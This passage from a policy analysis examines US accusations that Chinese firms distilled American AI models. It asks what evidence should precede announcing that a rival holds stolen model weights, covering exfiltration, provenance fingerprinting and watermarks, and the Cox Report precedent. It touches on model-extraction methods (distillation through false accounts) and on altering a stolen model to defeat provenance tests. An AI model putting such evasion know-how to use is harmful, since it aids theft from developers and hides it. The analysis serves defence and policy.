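The phrase doesn't specify which officials knew or when they found out. Any Chinese official who followed the industry would have known about the allegations after February 2026, when Anthropic publicly accused three of the firms. Knowledge in late 2024 would be more significant, because it would suggest that the firms had told the government or that the government was watching them closely.

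Under international law, private conduct counts as the state's own only if the state did something like instruct, direct or control it; knowing about it is not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70 percent chance that Chinese officials knew about the copying and, if they did, a 30 percent chance that they also directed it. The chance that they directed it is then 0.70 × 0.30, or 21 percent. A reader who takes "likely aware" to mean "likely responsible" would overestimate the chance of state responsibility by more than a factor of three.

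The same agencies use stronger language when they mean it. In August 2025, for example, CISA and its partners called the hackers exploiting telecoms routers "state-sponsored". A month after the September distillation advisory, ten agencies from seven countries, including the FBI, CISA and NSA, issued *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) with a downloadable file of technical indicators. The distillation advisory had three authors, all American. It named companies but stopped short of blaming Beijing, so it hardly counts as a public attribution.

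The headlines will have given many readers a different impression. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* both named China instead of the six companies, which is convenient in a headline but changes who is accused. The CyberScoop article went on to say that leaders in Beijing "tacitly encouraged" the practice without directing it. Even tacit encouragement goes further than awareness, since an official can know about something and be indifferent to it. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) kept to what the agencies had alleged.

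### Beijing's reply and the timing

China's Commerce Ministry first answered the accusation about K3 in the summer. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a spokesperson said that the charges lacked "any actual evidence" and did not account for the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. The spokesperson also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

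After the September advisory, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice and threatened to retaliate if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

The request for evidence is reasonable, as was Russia's over NotPetya. The double-standard argument is weaker because it covers only distillation as a technique, while the American complaint is also about false accounts and disguised traffic. An American firm that wants to learn from a Chinese model can often just download it with the developer's permission. The ministry also named none of the American companies it accused, so its accusation doesn't meet the standard it set for Washington's.

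Both main government documents came out shortly before planned meetings between President Trump and Xi Jinping. Kratsios signed the April memorandum three weeks before a summit planned for 14 May, and the agencies published their advisory in the same month as further planned talks, at which officials expected to discuss AI. The timing is weak evidence of whether the accusations are true. It may have influenced the wording, because a government that wanted the talks to go ahead had a reason to blame companies instead of the Chinese state. But the agencies would have used much the same wording if they had no evidence that Beijing was in charge.

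### No allegation of stolen weights

These accusers described firms that asked American models questions and kept the answers. None alleged that a Chinese firm or the Chinese government had stolen a model's weights. The agencies' advice to developers also addressed copying through queries. They recommended watching for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, and giving suspected copiers subtly worse answers without telling them. Worse answers might spoil a distillation campaign, but they could also harm honest customers mistaken for copiers. They would not stop a thief who already had the weights and could run the model privately.

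Press coverage sometimes missed this distinction too. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the April memorandum as being about foreign entities "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models, which suggests that they broke in and stole the model files. Yet the same article reported Kratsios's view that the copiers could not replicate the originals' full capabilities, which they could have done with a complete set of weights.

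## What standard to meet before announcing that a rival holds stolen weights

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly accused another state of holding stolen frontier model weights. The closest official document is a November report by two House committee chairmen (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on "capabilities extracted from American models", a claim about copying, not stolen files. The report has a classified annex, so officials may suspect more than they have announced.

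A theft of weights is plausible enough that governments should prepare for one. In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). In December the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). A developer at level 3 can keep out criminals but probably not a skilled government. Anthropic replied that RAND had no access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own August risk report had put state hackers who use previously unknown flaws outside the scope of its defences (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security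 Reviews Warn*, 2026).

Weak security makes a theft more likely, but it doesn't show that one has happened. It also does little to identify the thief, since any capable state could exploit it.

### The four links

A government that announces that a rival holds stolen weights has to be right that a complete copy left the developer's control, that the rival has it, and that the rival can run it. If the government also blames the rival for the theft, it has to be right that the rival state directed the theft.

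**The thieves took a complete copy.** A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would take about 44 hours to copy out at 100 megabits per second. If the developer's network records show only 300 gigabytes leaving, the thieves probably didn't get everything, because the weights would take up 500 gigabytes even if compressed to half a byte each. But intruders can delete records, and an employee could carry the files out on a drive. The thieves may also have taken an encrypted file without the key.

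Proof that intruders broke into a network is far from proof that they stole the weights. The intruders may have wanted emails, customer data or source code, or may have lost their access before they reached the weights. The SolarWinds hackers, for example, went no further into most of the networks they had gained access to.

Suppose the developer's records show two terabytes going to a rented server in the rival's capital. The renter could be an intelligence service, a local AI company, a criminal who hopes to sell the files, or a third country that wants to hide its role. The records can't show where the files went next. To establish that the rival has the weights, investigators need evidence from the rival's side, such as an agent in its laboratory, an intercepted conversation, access to its computers, or a new product that behaves suspiciously like the stolen model.

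**The rival can run the stolen model.** This is the easiest claim to establish for a country with a large AI industry, because a server or two with the best chips can hold a trillion weights. The rival also needs software that matches the model's design, which it may have to steal or reconstruct. Running thousands of copies takes far more chips, so the rival could have a working copy without gaining much from it. Intercepted test results would be good evidence that the model works, but chip purchases would be weak evidence because the rival wants chips anyway.

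The claim that **the state directed the theft** needs its own evidence, separate from evidence that the state holds the weights. A state may have ordered the theft but received a corrupted file, or it may have bought the weights afterwards from criminals without having ordered the theft.

### What tests of a model's origin can show

If the rival offers the public a model that it built from the stolen one, the developer can question it to test whether the two are related. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, built such a test from 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently picks the same wrong option and an unrelated model seldom picks it. A suspect model that repeats these mistakes is probably related to the original.

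When Zhang and colleagues set the test to flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs, it caught 87.8 percent of related ones. A positive result is therefore about 88 times as likely for a related pair as for an unrelated one, enough to raise a 20 percent probability that two models are related to about 96 percent. The tester needs detailed access to the original model but only needs to query the suspect one. However, the models tested had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to defeat the test, which a state hiding a theft might well do. They warn against using their test as the sole basis for attribution.

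A developer can make stolen weights easier to identify by marking the model in advance. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to phrase their conclusions on one subject, such as mathematics, using secret sentence structures. The owner later asks a suspect model 100 ordinary questions on that subject and counts how often the structures appear. The researchers set the threshold at 22 to keep the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 1,000 or less. In their tests, they found the mark in all 57 combinations of marked models and conditions, and in none of the unmarked models.

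Both tests have a serious weakness as evidence of stolen weights, because they also detect distillation. Zhang and colleagues counted distilled models as relatives. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on a marked model's answers picked up the mark even when only 5 percent of those answers were on the marked subject. Detecting both is useful to a developer who objects to copying of any kind. But if, to use invented numbers, a test flags 88 percent of models built from stolen weights and 80 percent of distilled ones, a match has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 for theft over distillation. The United States has already accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models, so anyone who believes that accusation should expect a match with one of the firms' products even if they stole no weights.

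Testing a suspect model against many originals also raises the risk of a false match. If an agency compares a Chinese model with 50 American ones, and each comparison has an independent 1 percent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 40 percent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces this risk by comparing all the candidates together and testing whether any is unusually close to the suspect. The method's precision and recall both stayed above 0.97, which implies false-positive and false-negative rates of about 3 percent or less. But half of the test cases were real derivatives. If only 1 suspect in 100 were, error rates of 3 percent would make about three-quarters of the reported matches false. The main experiments also used 100,000 prompts per model, and a developer might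 notice that many.

Other tests examine a model's internal workings. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) calls these "white-box" methods, which require the suspect's weights. An intelligence service that had copied part of the weights file from a rival's server could compare the numbers with those in the original. A distilled model would have different numbers, so an exact match would be very strong evidence that the rival had the weights.

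Origin tests require access to the suspect model, so outsiders cannot test one that the rival keeps secret. A state that stole a model to write malware or speed up its own research would have no reason to let outsiders query it. The tests are therefore most likely to detect theft when the thief sells the model, and finding no match in the rival's public products is weak evidence about what its intelligence service holds.

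### The Cox Report

The closest historical case is the 1999 American accusation that China had stolen nuclear warhead designs. In June 1998 the House set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite launches had helped China improve its missiles. The committee began investigating espionage at the nuclear weapons laboratories only in October, according to CISAC's *The Cox Committee Report*, and its report was ready in January.

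An early allegation was that China had obtained American encryption technology from a satellite that crashed soon after its launch in China. Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, writes in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that this turned out to be unfounded. The United States had lost the encryption equipment on Chinese soil, but that did not mean China had the technology.

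The evidence about warheads was better. In 1995 a man brought the CIA a secret Chinese document that described features of several American warheads, including the W88, a compact warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him, for reasons that remain unclear, but American analysts agreed that the document contained real American secrets.

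The committee released its public report on 25 May 1999. The report had 871 pages and made 38 recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. Its overview, summarised in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Nuclear Spying Allegations* (1999), began by claiming that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons. The committee said that this put China's design information on a par with America's, and that China would use the stolen information in its next generation of warheads.

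The intelligence agencies had finished their own damage assessment a month earlier, and a panel of outside experts had reviewed it. The Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report* collects the assessment's key findings. The agencies agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W88, and that this had probably accelerated its weapons programme. But they didn't know whether China had any blueprints, and they thought it more likely that China had used the information to guide its own work than to copy American warheads. China had also learned from publications, scientific contacts and its own research, and the agencies couldn't determine how much each source had contributed. They saw no sign that the spying had yet led China to deploy a new nuclear weapon.

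In December 1999 four scholars published a critique of the Cox Committee's work at Stanford University, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had long advised the government on arms control, argued that many of the committee's claims of nuclear theft were poorly supported and that it had overstated the damage. Alastair Iain Johnston, a China specialist, criticised its facts and inferences about Chinese politics. In a separate essay, *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky complained that the committee had not weighed the losses against the benefits to the United States of scientific contact with China. Cox's office published a rebuttal by Nicholas Rostow, which the Project on Defense Alternatives lists beside the critique. The critics had a point at least about tone, since the agencies'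 own experts had seen the secret evidence and made narrower claims.

The search for the culprit went worse. The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. One reason to suspect him was an old telephone call, listed in an American Institute of Physics timeline (1999), to a scientist suspected of giving China information about the neutron bomb. Los Alamos fired Lee in March 1999, two days after *The New York Times* reported on the investigation.

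The FBI never showed that Lee had given China anything about the W88. It found that he had copied secret programs for simulating nuclear explosions onto portable tapes, several of which investigators never recovered. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling these files, but not with giving them to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, and an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony against him. On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and the judge apologised to him, as the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2006) recounts.

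By then the FBI had widened its search beyond Los Alamos, and in 2000 it turned to missile secrets and the Defense Department. Documents with the relevant W88 information had gone to hundreds of addresses in the government, the armed forces and private companies. Many people could therefore have leaked the information, and no court has convicted anyone of leaking it.

In this case, the evidence that China possessed the secrets was good, at least for some of them. The evidence of how much China had benefited was mixed, and the evidence against Lee, the chief suspect, was poor. Investigators knew that China had W88 information but not who had supplied it. They also knew that Lee had copied files, but had not established whether China received them.

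An investigation of stolen weights could easily end up in the same position. A developer might prove that an engineer copied a model to a drive, while an agent abroad reports that a rival is testing an impressive new system. Together, these findings would not prove that the rival holds the stolen weights, because the engineer might have kept the drive, or the rival might have trained the system itself.

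A few measurements of a warhead such as the W88 can help a weapons designer, whereas a small part of a model's weights is nearly useless. A complete set works as soon as the thief can load it, without years of engineering. Proof that a rival holds the complete set would therefore be better evidence that it benefited than the W88 document was, but it would not settle how much the rival gained. If the rival's own models were only a few months behind, the stolen model might not help it for long.

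### Three positions on the standard

The standard governments use before blaming a state for any other serious operation can work here only if the agency separately rates its confidence that the rival has the weights. Those who favor this standard can point out that international law sets no special threshold for an accusation and that analysts already have a confidence scale. But agencies have mostly used that scale to rate who broke in. An agency could have high confidence that a rival's intelligence service entered a developer's network but no good evidence about what it took. Its confidence about the intrusion would then not support an announcement that the rival holds the weights.

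Others would want a higher standard because of how people might react to the announcement. If the public believed a rival had the country's best model, the government might feel justified in sabotaging the rival's data centres. Developers might skip safety tests to regain their lead, and officials might let them. False beliefs about a rival's strength have had such effects before. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, which added to the pressure for a larger American arsenal. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles.

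The risk of starting a race is a strong argument for a higher standard, but a true announcement could start one too, and no amount of proof would prevent that. A higher standard protects only against racing, or retaliating, over a theft that never happened. How high it should be depends on whether the government can announce a theft without committing itself to a response. The government can set a separate threshold for carrying out sabotage, but it has less control over how frightened companies behave.

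The opposite view is that a government should speak on weaker evidence, because waiting lets the harm occur. A rival can start using a stolen model within days, and nobody can take the copy back. It might use the model to find flaws in hospital or power company software, and other developers might have the same security hole that allowed the theft. Stolen weights also lose value as newer models come out, so a government that spends a year perfecting its attribution could end up announcing it after most of the danger has passed.

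But naming the holder would prevent only some of this harm. The developer can warn its competitors about the security hole on the first day. The cyber agency can tell hospitals to prepare for attacks by a model as good as the stolen one without saying who has it. Naming the rival mainly helps persuade allies to act against it, for example by restricting its chip supply, and the government can brief allies privately. Urgency is therefore a good reason to issue warnings on weak evidence, but a much poorer reason to announce that the rival has the weights.

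The threshold formula can accommodate these positions, since the people who hold them disagree less about logic than about facts. Someone who expects an announcement to set off a race will rate the harm of a mistake as very high, while someone who thinks allies will act only after a public accusation will rate the harm of silence as high.

### What an announcement gives away

The usual objections to publishing intelligence are stronger when the evidence concerns stolen weights. If the government reveals that it identified the model by a secret mark, the rival can try to train the mark away or filter it out of the model's answers. If the government reveals that it found the weights on a particular server, it loses access to that server and perhaps its only means of learning what the rival does with the model.

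A rival can learn something even from an announcement that includes no supporting details. Thieves may not know whether they have the developer's best model, an older version or a decoy, and an alarmed announcement would suggest that the files are genuine. Other governments and criminals would also learn that a second copy exists, possibly under weaker security than the developer's.

The developer's interests may also distort its account of a theft. It has the best evidence that a copy of the weights left its systems, but admitting this could drive away customers and bring lawsuits, so it may play down the theft. Once a theft is public, the developer may exaggerate the thief's skill to look less careless. A developer that wants tighter limits on its rivals' access to chips, or an excuse for losing its lead, may also be too quick to see its own work in a competitor's product.

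The government should therefore have its own investigators examine the original records instead of relying on the developer's summary. Developers could help by depositing the details of any secret mark, and the method for detecting it, with a neutral laboratory before any theft occurs. Nobody could then accuse them of designing the test to fit the suspect.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer finds that intruders have spent two weeks in the network where it stores its best model. Large encrypted transfers went to a server abroad. An intercept suggests that a government laboratory in a rival state has received "the American system", and the intruders' tools resemble those of the rival's intelligence service. The analysts estimate each link on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

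- A complete copy left: 90 percent.
- The rival has it: 85 percent.
- The rival can run it: 90 percent.
- The rival directed the theft: 80 percent.

The probability that the rival holds a usable copy is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 69 percent. The probability that it also directed the theft is 0.69 × 0.80, or about 55 percent. The 69 percent is the whole probability, not just a minimum like the product for the earlier chain from a machine to a state, because a rival can't hold a usable copy unless a complete one got out.

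Officials then consider four steps, each depending on a different claim. For each step, they estimate on an arbitrary scale the harm of taking it if the claim is false (F) and the harm of not taking it if the claim is true (S). The probability threshold for each step is F / (F + S).

| Step | Claim it depends on | Probability | F | S | Threshold | Take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the rival privately | The rival has the copy | 77% | 5 | 10 | 33% | Yes |
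| Announce a suspected theft, naming no state | A complete copy left | 90% | 20 | 20 | 50% | Yes |
| Announce that the rival holds the weights | The rival has a usable copy | 69% | 90 | 30 | 75% | No |
| Sabotage the rival's data centre | The rival has a usable copy and directed the theft | 55% | 950 | 50 | 95% | No |

S is small for sabotage because the rival could keep a backup elsewhere, so destroying one data centre might accomplish little.

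A month later the intelligence service gets into a computer at the rival's laboratory. It finds records of the model running and the complete file, which matches the developer's. The analysts raise each of the first three links to 98 percent, which makes the probability of possession about 94 percent. The file doesn't show who ordered the theft, so the fourth link stays at 80 percent and the whole chain comes to about 75 percent. The government can justify announcing that the rival holds the weights but is still far from justifying sabotage.

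The answers depend heavily on the estimates of harm. If officials expected the announcement to make developers abandon safety tests, they might raise F for the possession statement from 90 to 270. This would raise the threshold to 90 percent, which only the later evidence meets. If they instead expected attacks within weeks that only a public accusation could help prevent, they might leave F at 90 and raise S from 30 to 90. This would lower the threshold to 50 percent, and the original evidence would be enough.

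### A graded scheme

The scheme below is this reference's own reasoning, and no government has adopted it. The percentages come from the invented case and are starting points that officials should adjust to the harms they expect.

| Step | Evidence that would warrant it | Starting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning to the rival | Signs that a copy left, and some specific reason to think this rival has it | About one in three that the rival has it |
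| Public statement of suspected theft | Records, or a confession, showing that someone probably took a complete copy | More likely than not that a complete copy left |
| Public statement of possession | Evidence from the rival's side that it has the weights and can run them, from at least two sources that one forger could not have planted | 75 to 90 percent that the rival holds a usable copy |
| Coercive response | All of the above, plus direct evidence that the state ordered or controlled the theft | At least 95 percent on the whole chain |

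A government can privately warn a rival on weak evidence because a mistaken warning does little harm. But the warning may prompt a guilty rival to hide the weights better, so a government that is watching the rival's laboratory may prefer to wait.

A government announcing a suspected theft should say what it believes was taken and how other developers can protect themselves. It should name a state only if the evidence about the intruders would support an ordinary public attribution of the break-in. Even then, officials should say that they don't know whether that state has a working copy of the weights. They could acceptably say, "Hackers working for this government entered the network, and we have not established what they took."

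The requirement for evidence from the rival's side is the most important rule in the scheme. Without it, investigators could study the developer's network thoroughly and be highly confident about the break-in, but still be guessing about whether the rival has the weights. A match on an origin test would count toward the requirement only if investigators could rule out distillation, for example because the developer had never let outsiders use the model. A government claiming possession should also give a separate confidence level for each link, as the 1999 damage assessment roughly did. Readers could then see which part of the claim was weak, and a later correction to one part wouldn't discredit the rest.

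If the government cannot publish its best evidence of possession without losing the source, it should at least let analysts from a few allied countries examine the evidence and state their own conclusions. It should also have a team of its own argue for other explanations, particularly that the rival trained a similar model itself, distilled the original, or obtained a decoy.

"Coercive response" covers measures with very different legal requirements. A government could impose mild economic sanctions at a lower threshold than the table gives, since most are lawful even against the wrong state. But if the rival only copied files, the United States might have no right to take countermeasures under its own view of spying, even with conclusive proof that the rival's government ordered the theft. Copying a file is almost certainly not an armed attack, which is required for using force in self-defence.
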